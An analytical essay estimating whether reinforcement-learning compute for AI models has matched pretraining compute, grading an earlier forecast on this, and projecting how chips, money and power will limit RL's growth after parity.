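Finding a training recipe that works also takes GPU time. The whole study by Khatri and colleagues took at least four times as many GPU-hours as its longest run. Some recipes became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and some that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones. A developer therefore can't choose a recipe from small experiments alone, although fitting a curve to the early part of a run reduces the compute needed by predicting the rest.

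Olmo 3's RL took about 12 GPU-hours in total, including experiments, for every GPU-hour of its final runs, while its pretraining took about three. If a company with those ratios split its GPU-hours equally between RL and pretraining, its final RL run would use only about a quarter as many GPU-hours as its final pretraining run, leaving it well short of own-model parity.

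## Judging whether parity has been reached

Despite these obstacles, xAI claimed parity in July 2025, two months after Josh You's essay. Other developers have since given hints about their own models, but they use different units and count different kinds of training.

### Grok 4's unlabelled bars

When xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, it showed a chart, which Ord reproduces, of the pretraining and RL compute used for recent Grok models. The bars have no numbers, but the two for Grok 4 are about the same size, and Grok 4 appears to have had as much pretraining as Grok 3. In its written announcement, xAI described running RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

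This is a claim of own-model parity, but xAI didn't say what unit the bars use. If they show GPU-time, RL may have used only about a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining. xAI also reported that new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times more compute-efficient. That could mean the chips did more arithmetic per second or the model learned more from the same arithmetic. Only the first would bring RL closer to parity in FLOP.

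According to R&D World, Elon Musk said at the launch that training had increased tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, or 100 times in total. If the chart is right, the second increase can't be in total compute, because adding an equal amount of RL to Grok 3's pretraining would at most double the total. It makes sense only as an increase in RL, which is how The Information reported it.

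Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, claimed that Colossus had allowed ten times more RL compute than any rival model had used. He could know xAI's own figure, but competitors don't publish theirs.

Epoch AI's figures don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6e26 FLOP and, in its summary of findings, that training Grok 4 took about 5e26. If Grok 4's total includes all of Grok 3's pretraining, only about 4e25 FLOP is left for RL, or about 9 percent of the pretraining compute. If RL had matched pretraining in FLOP, the total should be about 9e26. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague".

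The size of the cluster gives a rough check. About 140 days passed between the two releases. In that time, 200,000 chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second could have performed at most 2.4e27 FLOP. The last column of the table shows the utilisation each reading requires if the whole cluster ran only RL throughout.

| Reading of the evidence | Grok 4's RL compute | Share of Grok 3's total | Utilisation required |
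|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 minus its total for Grok 3 | 4e25 FLOP | 9% | 1.7% |
| Nesov's calculation from xAI's prices | 6e25 FLOP | 13% | 2.5% |
| Half of Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 | 2.5e26 FLOP | 54% | 10% |
| As much as Epoch AI's total for Grok 3 | 4.6e26 FLOP | 100% | 19% |

All four fall within the two ranges Denain and Wu assumed for RL. The last is unlikely, because xAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving Grok 3 to customers. If RL had used half of the cluster's time, matching Grok 3's total would have required 38 percent utilisation, which is normal for pretraining but very high for RL.

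Grok 4 is also the best candidate for frontier convergence, because Grok 3 was the largest known run before it. If reaching "the scale of" the largest runs means coming within a factor of ten, Grok 4's RL qualifies on every reading except the lowest, which misses narrowly. If it means equalling them, Grok 4's RL qualifies only on the highest reading. The case is stronger when measured in chip time, because xAI ran RL on the cluster it had built for its largest training runs, apparently for about as much GPU-time as pretraining.

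### GPT-5 and the effect of a smaller base model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and didn't disclose its RL compute. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 200 percent of pretraining compute, and its median estimate for the whole run was about 5e25 FLOP. With that total, RL would have used about 4.5e24 FLOP at the low end of the range and 3.3e25 at the high end. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-5 reached own-model parity.

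The range is much more informative about convergence at the frontier. Even 3.3e25 FLOP is only a fifteenth of Grok 4's estimated total, and 4.5e24 FLOP is less than a hundredth.

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 was the first main version of GPT to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It is hard to say how much less, because Epoch AI's two sets of evidence about GPT-4.5 disagree. Working backwards from benchmark scores gives 6.4e25 FLOP. On models whose compute Epoch AI knew, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2, and the 90 percent interval for the error ran up to a factor of five.

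Epoch AI based a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending on the cluster and the length of the run, because it had better evidence about these than about FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the low figures together give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high figures give 5.7e26.

Even the lower of these is about twice the benchmark estimate, so GPT-4.5 probably used more than 1e26 FLOP. A run of 5e25 FLOP would then be less than half the size of OpenAI's largest run, and perhaps only a fifth.

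The size of the base model can change the ratio of RL to pretraining compute considerably. Suppose a developer has pretrained a large model with 1e26 FLOP and has another 1e25 FLOP for RL. If it uses the large model, RL compute is 10 percent of pretraining compute. If it uses a model with a quarter of the active weights, pretrained on the same text, pretraining takes 2.5e25 FLOP and the same RL budget is 40 percent of that. Each attempt also takes a quarter of the compute to generate and learn from, so the developer can run four times as many.

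The RL run still uses 1e25 FLOP, so the developer has moved closer to own-model parity without getting any closer to the largest runs in the world. If other companies' largest runs grow fivefold over the next year and the developer stays at 1e25, it will move further from frontier convergence, with a gap five times as wide.

Commercial pressure made the slower experiments on a larger model less attractive to OpenAI. Epoch AI points to competition from Anthropic, whose models had been better at programming, and to the long wait for a model called GPT-5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You said that OpenAI probably regarded GPT-4.5's weakness at programming as a "big disaster".

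The supply of chips also mattered. If GPT-5 had continued the earlier pattern of hundredfold increases, pretraining alone would have taken about 1e27 FLOP. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would need at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers and run experiments.

GPT-5 may have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So GPT-5's smaller final run doesn't imply that OpenAI was training less overall.

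### Where the other developers stood at the end of 2025

By November 2025, Ord thought that RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite matched pretraining compute but was "probably not far off". He meant own-model parity. He had no figures from the three companies and seems to have extrapolated from o1 and o3.

In his illustration, RL brought o1's total training compute to 1.01 times its pretraining compute, and o3's to 1.1 times. Another tenfold increase in RL, which he inferred for GPT-5 from its use of tokens, would bring the total to twice pretraining, with RL and pretraining equal. But he assumed the 1.01 figure. If RL had started at 0.1 percent of pretraining instead of 1 percent, the same two steps would have brought it to only 10 percent of pretraining. His judgement is a reasonable guess, but not a separate measurement.

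In December 2025, DeepSeek put the post-training budget for its model V3.2 at more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. This ratio compares costs rather than compute, and it includes post-training other than reinforcement learning. It is also only a lower limit, but a company that had reached parity would be unlikely to report it as "more than 10 percent", so V3.2 was probably well short.

DeepSeek's figure also helps check the pace of growth. All the post-training that led to R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, took 5.5 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining. If pretraining took about the same compute for both models, the ratio had only roughly doubled in 11 months. Had it grown tenfold every four months, it would have risen more than 500-fold, and post-training would have used about 30 times as much compute as pretraining.

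DeepSeek had fewer chips than the leading American companies, so it may have been unable to grow as fast as they did. Its figure can't rule out tenfold growth at OpenAI or xAI, but it does show that a capable developer with a well-known reasoning model didn't follow the trend.

### Cursor passes its base model

Cursor made the clearest claim of parity on 9 February 2026, when it announced that the compute used to post-train Composer 1.5 "even surpasses" the compute used to pretrain its base model. This meets the test for own-model parity if RL accounted for most of the post-training compute, which seems likely because Cursor attributed the new model to a twentyfold increase in RL.

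Together, the two statements suggest that Composer 1's RL used at least about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining, if RL was nearly all of the post-training and "20x" refers to compute. Cursor then went from that share to parity in a single step that took a few months. A developer whose RL is still a small share of pretraining can evidently close the gap that quickly.

Cursor left out the name of the base model, its size and the unit of compute. Without the model's size, readers also cannot tell how close Composer 1.5 came to the largest runs.

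Scale AI supplies training data and RL environments to AI developers. Later that month, its head of product for RL environments told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure describes one supplier's work, not compute. AI developers don't need Scale AI to pretrain on existing text, so RL could make up a far larger share of Scale AI's work than of its customers' compute.

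Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85 percent of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". The other 15 percent went into the open base model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor therefore used 5.7 times as much compute on the model as Moonshot did.

The 85 percent includes continued pretraining as well as RL. Cursor trained the previous version, Composer 2, by continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 before starting RL, and Composer 2.5 uses the same base. Continued pretraining counts as pretraining, so if it took 35 of the 85 percentage points, pretraining and RL would each account for 50 percent of the total. RL is ahead if continued pretraining and any supervised fine-tuning together took less than 35 points. This seems likely given how much emphasis Cursor puts on RL, but Cursor doesn't give the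 split.

The comparison also depends on whether the figures are in GPU-hours or FLOP. If they are in GPU-hours, all 85 points are RL, and RL's utilisation was a fifth of pretraining's, then RL used as many FLOP as 17 points of pretraining, compared with 15 for the base model. RL would fall behind if even a little of the 85 points were continued pretraining. However, Cursor probably used FLOP for both figures, because Moonshot's FLOP would have been easier to estimate, from the number of weights and tokens, than its hours on another company's chips.

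Cursor also trains Composer on real use. It serves new versions of the model to its customers, uses their interactions as reward signals, and releases an improved version several times a day. The chips that write code for a customer may therefore also be generating attempts for RL. Cursor could count all of that compute as training or all of it as customer service, and the ratio would change even though the chips did the same work. Cursor doesn't explain which method it used for the 85 percent, or whether the figure includes this kind of training.

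Composer 2.5 is strong evidence for own-model parity but only weak evidence for frontier convergence. Its total compute would match Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP only if its base model, Kimi K2.5, took 7.5e25 FLOP to pretrain, about twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. That seems unlikely for a model its developer releases for free. Cursor's share alone would reach 1e26 FLOP only if the base model took about 1.8e25 FLOP.

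### When pretraining grows again

Own-model parity can be lost when a developer moves to a larger model. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, using ten times as much total compute. If Composer 2.5's total is 100 units, including 85 units of Cursor's additional training, the new model's total is 1,000. The same 85 units would be 8.5 percent of that, so Cursor would have to increase its additional training tenfold to keep the same ratio.

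OpenAI may have gone through a similar change. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements on 22 November 2026 of how well the company's pretrained models predict text, and proposed using such measurements to set shared safety limits for the industry. The measurements also offer a rare look at OpenAI's pretraining, whose compute is the denominator of the ratio.

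The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each actual next token in a text it wasn't trained on. A lower number means better predictions. The table converts the published figures into typical probabilities (geometric means), assuming the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
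|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| A recent OpenAI model that solved open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which uses the company's internal code as the test text. Microsoft had access to the same text and uses the same tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens), so its figure is directly comparable. According to the newsletter thezvi, which reports Microsoft's figure, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a marked improvement that starts with GPT-5.3 and continues through GPT-6.2.

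GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat period, scoring about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. This fits Epoch AI's view that OpenAI put more compute into GPT-4.5 than into GPT-5, and that GPT-5's gains came mainly from post-training. The newsletter also concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

The perplexity chart can't show by itself that pretraining compute stayed flat until GPT-5.2 and rose steeply afterwards, because a developer can lower perplexity with better algorithms or cleaner data and no additional compute. More code in the training data would also lower perplexity on this test, since the test text is code. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but doesn't say how much came from each.

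Even with the same algorithms and data, converting perplexity into compute requires knowing its floor, the lowest value any model could reach. The floor is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and OpenAI says it doesn't know where the floor is. If the distance to the floor shrinks by about 21 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 11 times as much compute with a floor of 0.2 and about 95 times as much with a floor of 0.5. The 21 percent is invented, but the estimate would still depend on the floor if the value were different.

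The flat part of the chart may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer divides a passage into 240 tokens where the old one used 250. A model that predicts the whole passage equally well has the same total log loss spread over fewer tokens, so its log-perplexity rises from 0.91 to about 0.95. Real progress between the two models would then look smaller than it was. Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

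These figures barely reflect RL. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, which RL improves, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a company could multiply its RL compute by 100 without changing the chart much.

The chart therefore indicates the likely direction of OpenAI's pretraining compute, but not the ratio of RL to pretraining compute. If pretraining compute stayed near GPT-4's level until GPT-5.2, RL compute had a fixed and fairly low level to match, and OpenAI could have reached own-model parity during that time. If pretraining compute then rose tenfold, an RL run that had just matched the old pretraining run would use only 10 percent as much compute as the new one. Perplexity doesn't show whether OpenAI increased RL compute enough to make up the difference.

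Other companies could publish similar measurements, but Anthropic may have to wait. It is in a quiet period until 14 December 2026 following its stock market listing, and thezvi argues that securities law makes releasing such figures before then risky.

The denominator for frontier convergence also changes over time. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, they reached about 1.9e27 FLOP by May 2026. An RL run that matched the frontier in July 2025 would then have been only about a quarter the size of the largest runs by May 2026.

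### Grading the forecast

In the grades below, "within a year" means by the end of May 2026. The table also includes grades for own-model parity, because most of the disclosures are about it.

| Yardstick | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Own-model parity at any developer, counting all post-training | Cursor's statement about Composer 1.5 | Met by February 2026 |
| Own-model parity at any developer, RL alone, in FLOP | Grok 4's chart has no unit, and Cursor's 85 percent includes other training | Cannot be told, but likely |
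| Own-model parity at DeepSeek | Post-training at "more than 10 percent" of pretraining cost in December 2025 | Not met with V3.2 |
| Own-model parity at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Ord's judgement, and Epoch AI's range of 10 to 200 percent for GPT-5 | Cannot be told |
| Frontier convergence in GPU-time | xAI's account of Grok 4 | Met in July 2025, if the account is accurate |
| Frontier convergence in FLOP | Estimates of Grok 4's RL from 4e25 to 4.6e26 | Cannot be told |

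The row for frontier convergence in FLOP is closest to what Josh You predicted. A looser standard would change its grade. If an RL run only had to be within a factor of ten of the largest run, Grok 4 would count as a success on nearly all the estimates.

If Grok 4 does count, convergence came much sooner than the essay's inputs implied. Those inputs gave a central date of April 2026, or January 2026 at the fastest growth rate in the essay's range. The essay's starting level for RL compute was probably too low. If Grok 4 used 6e25 FLOP for RL in July 2025, and RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, the level in May would have been about 1.9e25 FLOP. This is about 30 times the 6e23 FLOP that the essay took from DeepSeek-R1, and the corrected figure for R1 is even lower.

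The forecast may therefore have reached the right deadline from the wrong inputs. One company either started with much more RL compute than the public examples suggested or increased it faster than tenfold every four months. Grok 4 supports the claim that RL would soon reach the scale of the largest runs, but it is poor evidence for the growth rate Josh You used in the forecast.

A little new information could change the two most important grades. xAI could change the Grok 4 grade by labeling the axis of the chart it has already shown. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could settle own-model parity by publishing the ratio of RL to pretraining compute for one model, provided they gave the unit and separated RL from the rest of post-training.

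## How fast RL compute can grow after parity

After parity, a developer can no longer multiply its RL compute without making the whole training run much larger. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, the next tenfold increase in RL compute takes 15 to 20 months, whereas the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took about four. A developer can grow RL compute faster for a while by diverting chips from experiments and from serving customers, or by buying a larger share of the world's supply, but these sources are limited.

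### The cost of the next tenfold increase

Let s be RL's share of a run's training compute. If the developer multiplies RL compute by k and leaves pretraining unchanged, the whole run grows by this factor:

Growth of the total = 1 − s + s × k

The table begins with the step from o1 to o3 in Ord's illustration and adds three more tenfold increases. The last column shows how long each increase takes if the total can grow only fourfold a year.

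| RL as a multiple of pretraining | Total as a multiple of pretraining | Growth of the total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times | 3 weeks |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times | 15 months |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times | 19 months |

On these assumptions, the step from o1 to o3 barely increased total training compute. The step that ends at parity takes slightly longer than the four months in which RL compute had been growing tenfold, so the slowdown begins a little before parity. If s is RL's share of the run's compute, the total grows s times as fast as RL, with both rates in orders of magnitude a year. RL had been growing at 3 and the total can grow at only 0.6, so the limit starts to slow RL when RL reaches a fifth of the run.

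Limiting growth in total training compute to fourfold a year hardly changes the date of parity. RL would need 4.1 months to go from a fifth of the run's compute to half, compared with 2.4 months at the old pace. The limit also doesn't apply yet to a developer whose latest model used much less compute than its largest possible run would, as seems to have been the case with GPT-5.

### Freezing pretraining or growing both stages

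Suppose pretraining and RL each use one unit of compute, and the total grows fourfold a year. If pretraining stays at one unit, RL can use seven of the eight units available after one year, a sevenfold increase. After two years it can use 31 of 32 units, which is 4.4 times as much as the year before, and in the third year it grows 4.1 times. A developer that holds pretraining compute constant therefore gets most of the extra RL growth in the first year.

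A developer could put all its training compute into RL by reusing a base model it already has. RL's share would rise from half to all of that compute, which would double RL compute only once. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the developer could get the same doubling by waiting six months.

A developer that freezes pretraining may get less from each increase in RL compute. In experiments with chess models, RL added more to models that had seen more pretraining data. If the developer instead increases pretraining compute sixfold in the first year, only two of the eight units remain for RL, so RL compute only doubles.

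All of these times depend on how fast the largest runs are growing now. In a note, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the trend at four to five times a year but says there is little data on closed models after early 2025, so the current rate is partly an extrapolation. The next table also includes threefold growth because the total computing power of the world's AI chips grew about that fast in 2025.

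| Growth of total training compute | Tenfold RL from parity, pretraining fixed | Tenfold RL, both stages growing | One doubling of both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 19 months | 25 months | 7.6 months |
| 4 times a year | 15 months | 20 months | 6 months |
| 5 times a year | 13 months | 17 months | 5.2 months |

Even in the fastest case, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes more than three times as long as it did between o1 and o3. The difference between fourfold and fivefold growth barely affected the date of convergence, but it now changes the time each tenfold increase takes by two or three months.

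For a developer short of chips, s should be RL's share of chip time. If RL takes a tenth of a run's FLOP and uses its chips a fifth as efficiently as pretraining, it takes 36 percent of the chip time. Ten times as much RL would multiply the run's FLOP by 1.9 but its chip time by 4.2, so a forecaster who used the FLOP share would greatly underestimate the chip time needed. Better software can raise RL compute without new chips. Doubling RL's utilisation gives the developer twice as many FLOP from the same chip time, though utilisation can't keep doubling for long.

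### Taking chips from experiments

Final training runs use only a small part of developers' research and development compute, so they could grow faster than the total for a time. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to work such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

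They found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the training compute of its models and compared it with the published spending, allowing three months between the spending and a model's release. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million.

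The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, which is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Either way, final runs accounted for well under half of the spending at all three companies.

A small cut in experiments could therefore free enough compute for a large increase in RL. Suppose a developer has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 10 for final runs, split evenly between pretraining and RL. If it cuts everything else from 90 units to 80, a reduction of 11 percent, RL can grow from 5 units to 15. This doubles the compute for final runs, which would otherwise take six months at a growth rate of fourfold a year. If the developer moved 40 units instead of 10, RL would reach 45 units,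 nine times its starting level.

These units are dollars, and a dollar buys more FLOP in some kinds of work than in others. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. Final runs therefore probably have a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. The spending share is more useful when considering moving chips from one use to the other.

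A developer may not be able to do without the experiments. If every increase in RL compute needs a matching increase in experiments, the final run can't take a larger share of the research budget, and RL compute can grow only as fast as that budget. Epoch AI thinks this constrained GPT-5, whose post-training OpenAI scaled as far as its time, experimental compute and training data allowed.

A company behind the leaders can learn from what others have already tried, so it may need fewer experiments and could put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to use for training. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether this is generally true.

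### Taking chips from customers

Developers also use a large part of their compute to serve customers. Media reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud compute spending at $16 billion, and Epoch AI had estimated about $9 billion for research and development that year. If both figures are right, and final runs still took a tenth of the research budget, those runs accounted for about 6 percent of OpenAI's compute spending.

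The chips that serve customers are well suited to RL, since generating an RL attempt is nearly the same work as answering a customer. But each chip that a developer moves to RL stops earning money, and if the developer trains a model to reason ten times longer, it may need those chips back to serve customers as soon as it releases the model.

OpenAI had enough chips at the start of 2026 to increase its RL compute substantially. Epoch AI estimates that the company ended 2025 with computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 at the end of 2023. If OpenAI had used a tenth of that for 90 days of RL at 8 percent utilisation, the run would have used about 1.1e26 FLOP. That is between 3 and 24 times the RL compute of GPT-5, given the range of Epoch AI's estimate for that model.

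OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years, while its main models had grown far less. It could probably have managed one more tenfold increase in RL compute without waiting for new data centres, as long as it had enough tasks and a recipe that worked at that scale. A company in that position can catch up in one jump, but afterwards its runs can grow only as fast as its chip supply.

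### Buying a larger share of the world's chips

A developer's supply of compute can grow faster than the world's. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and because newer chips do more work per watt, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025.

Developers could do this because most AI chips were being used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent. Google and Meta owned another third, but they needed much of it for cloud customers and for video and ad recommendations, so their frontier laboratories may have had only about half of that third. Together, the five developers probably had less than half of the world's total.

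These shares are rough. About 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. A three-month delay between sale and use leaves about 16 million in operation, and a six-month delay leaves 12 million. The range for OpenAI comes largely from this difference.

Epoch AI calculates how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total grows. If they started with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled their supply every year while the world's tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. They could sustain this pace for less time if other leading developers also grew this fast.

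This source can add only a limited amount to RL compute. If the two companies went from 20 percent of the world's AI chips to all of them, their compute would grow fivefold on top of the growth in world supply. That is less than one tenfold step, and it would take them more than five years.

When one leading developer rents compute from another, their combined supply doesn't grow. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal lets Anthropic run larger jobs but leaves xAI with fewer chips for its own. The price of a GPU-hour also rose by about 30 percent in 2026, so the same dollar budget bought less RL compute.

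The limits are looser for a company far from the frontier. Cursor can plan its much larger next model because its partner SpaceXAI already has the chips, while the largest developers have no bigger partner whose chips they could use.

### Power, money and halted runs

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expected to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If chips kept improving at the same rate as before, computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If pretraining and RL compute both grew at that rate, a tenfold increase in RL compute would take 23 months.

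Money may become the tighter limit. World spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if that spending more than doubles every year, even as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

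If spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would still grow, but much more slowly. Suppose spending levels off after a year in which the stock tripled, chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, and owners keep all their old ones. The stock would less than double in the first year and would take between five and six years to grow tenfold. RL compute could grow only about that fast, unless developers moved chips to RL from other uses.

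A developer can also stop a run by choice, for example while it fixes a safety problem. The faster RL compute was growing, the further a halt sets it back. If it was growing tenfold every four months, a two-week halt leaves it about 23 percent below where it would have been. At fourfold a year, the same halt leaves it 5 percent below. Only a much longer pause would change the trend after parity. At the fourfold rate, six months without growth would leave RL compute at half of what it would have been.

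### Whether progress slows as well

Growth in RL compute will almost certainly slow after parity, but people disagree about how much this matters. In November 2025, Ord called the next one or two tenfold increases in RL compute "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". By his estimate, developers had already increased RL compute a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by nearly a million.

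He thinks matching one of the jumps between early GPT models would also take a millionfold increase in RL compute. At fourfold growth a year, that would take ten years, or about five if RL proved as effective as inference for each tenfold increase in compute. Fourfold growth starts to look unaffordable well before either period ends.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord said he thought RL compute could still grow cheaply by about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute. He thought it could then grow tenfold again, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times more compute.

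The estimate of GPT-4.5's compute based on the size of OpenAI's cluster roughly supports this, because it is 2.4 to 11 times the estimate for GPT-5. Suppose GPT-5's RL used a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. If OpenAI kept the same base model and raised total training compute to GPT-4.5's level, RL compute could grow 16 to 115 times, which is one or two tenfold steps. If GPT-5's RL already used as much compute as its pretraining, RL compute could grow only 4 to 22 times, and the second step would probably not be possible.

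Ord therefore expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He meant that compute, which had been a major reason for AI progress, might become about half as important, not that progress would run at half speed. In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a page collecting his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he adds that the boost from compute wouldn't disappear completely and that new ways of scaling might appear.

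One reader of his original essay accepted that RL compute would grow more slowly once developers had to enlarge their whole compute budget. But he or she expected the next 1,000-fold increase in RL compute to bring at least as much benefit as the last, mainly by letting models complete longer tasks.

Both claims could be right, because one is about the pace and the other is about the total gain. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, a thousandfold increase takes a year. If RL compute starts at parity, pretraining compute stays fixed, and their total grows fourfold a year, the same increase takes about four and a half years. Even if the next thousandfold increase is as valuable as the last, its benefits would arrive several times more slowly.

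Ord and the reader disagree more directly about who will pay for longer answers. Ord doubts that most customers would pay much more per query. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription pays a little under $1 a day, and he thinks ordinary consumers might soon accept about $10 a day at most. That would allow roughly one tenfold increase in inference, after which further growth would depend on falling costs. The reader replied that customers will pay more for longer tasks because those tasks are worth more. This seems more likely for a company buying programming work than for someone using a chatbot at home, and Ord accepts that some industrial users might pay far more.

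### How much better methods could make up

Falling prices would reduce the problem. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting reached the same score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

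Part of that fall may be specific to benchmarks, because Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them and seem more brittle in general. Still, if a given answer gets cheaper this quickly, developers can serve the same customers with fewer chips and use the rest for RL.

Better methods can also improve RL itself. But if RL compute grows fourfold a year instead of a thousandfold, methods would have to become 250 times more efficient every year to make up for the lost growth.

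A method that steepens the curve helps in a different way, by making every later increase in compute produce more improvement. Khatri and colleagues roughly doubled the slope with ScaleRL. With twice the slope, one tenfold increase in compute brings as much improvement as two did before. But if that increase takes 20 months, progress from RL would still be 2.5 times slower than at the old pace, when two tenfold increases took eight months.

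Growth in pretraining could make up more of the difference. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, possibly through more pretraining. By Ord's exchange rate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth a millionfold increase in RL, so a fourfold increase in pretraining is worth a 64-fold increase in RL. If both stages grow fourfold a year, the combined effect equals that of a 256-fold increase in RL. That is 80 percent of the earlier thousandfold pace when measured in orders of magnitude, which is how the gains add up.

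That calculation relies on a very rough exchange rate and assumes that gains from the two stages add together. It also requires pretraining to grow again, and Ord thinks it has stalled. Epoch AI itself says a shortage of high-quality text is one thing that could prevent a return to the old trend. The size of any slowdown may therefore depend at least as much on the supply of pretraining data as on RL.

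Benchmark scores could hide a slowdown for some time. Ord points out that scores on a test that ignores cost can keep rising simply because developers spend more on inference, and he gives the example of METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Developers also apply RL mostly to tasks that they can score automatically and care enough about to train on. Benchmarks tend to contain the same kinds of task, so progress could slow first in work that they don't measure.
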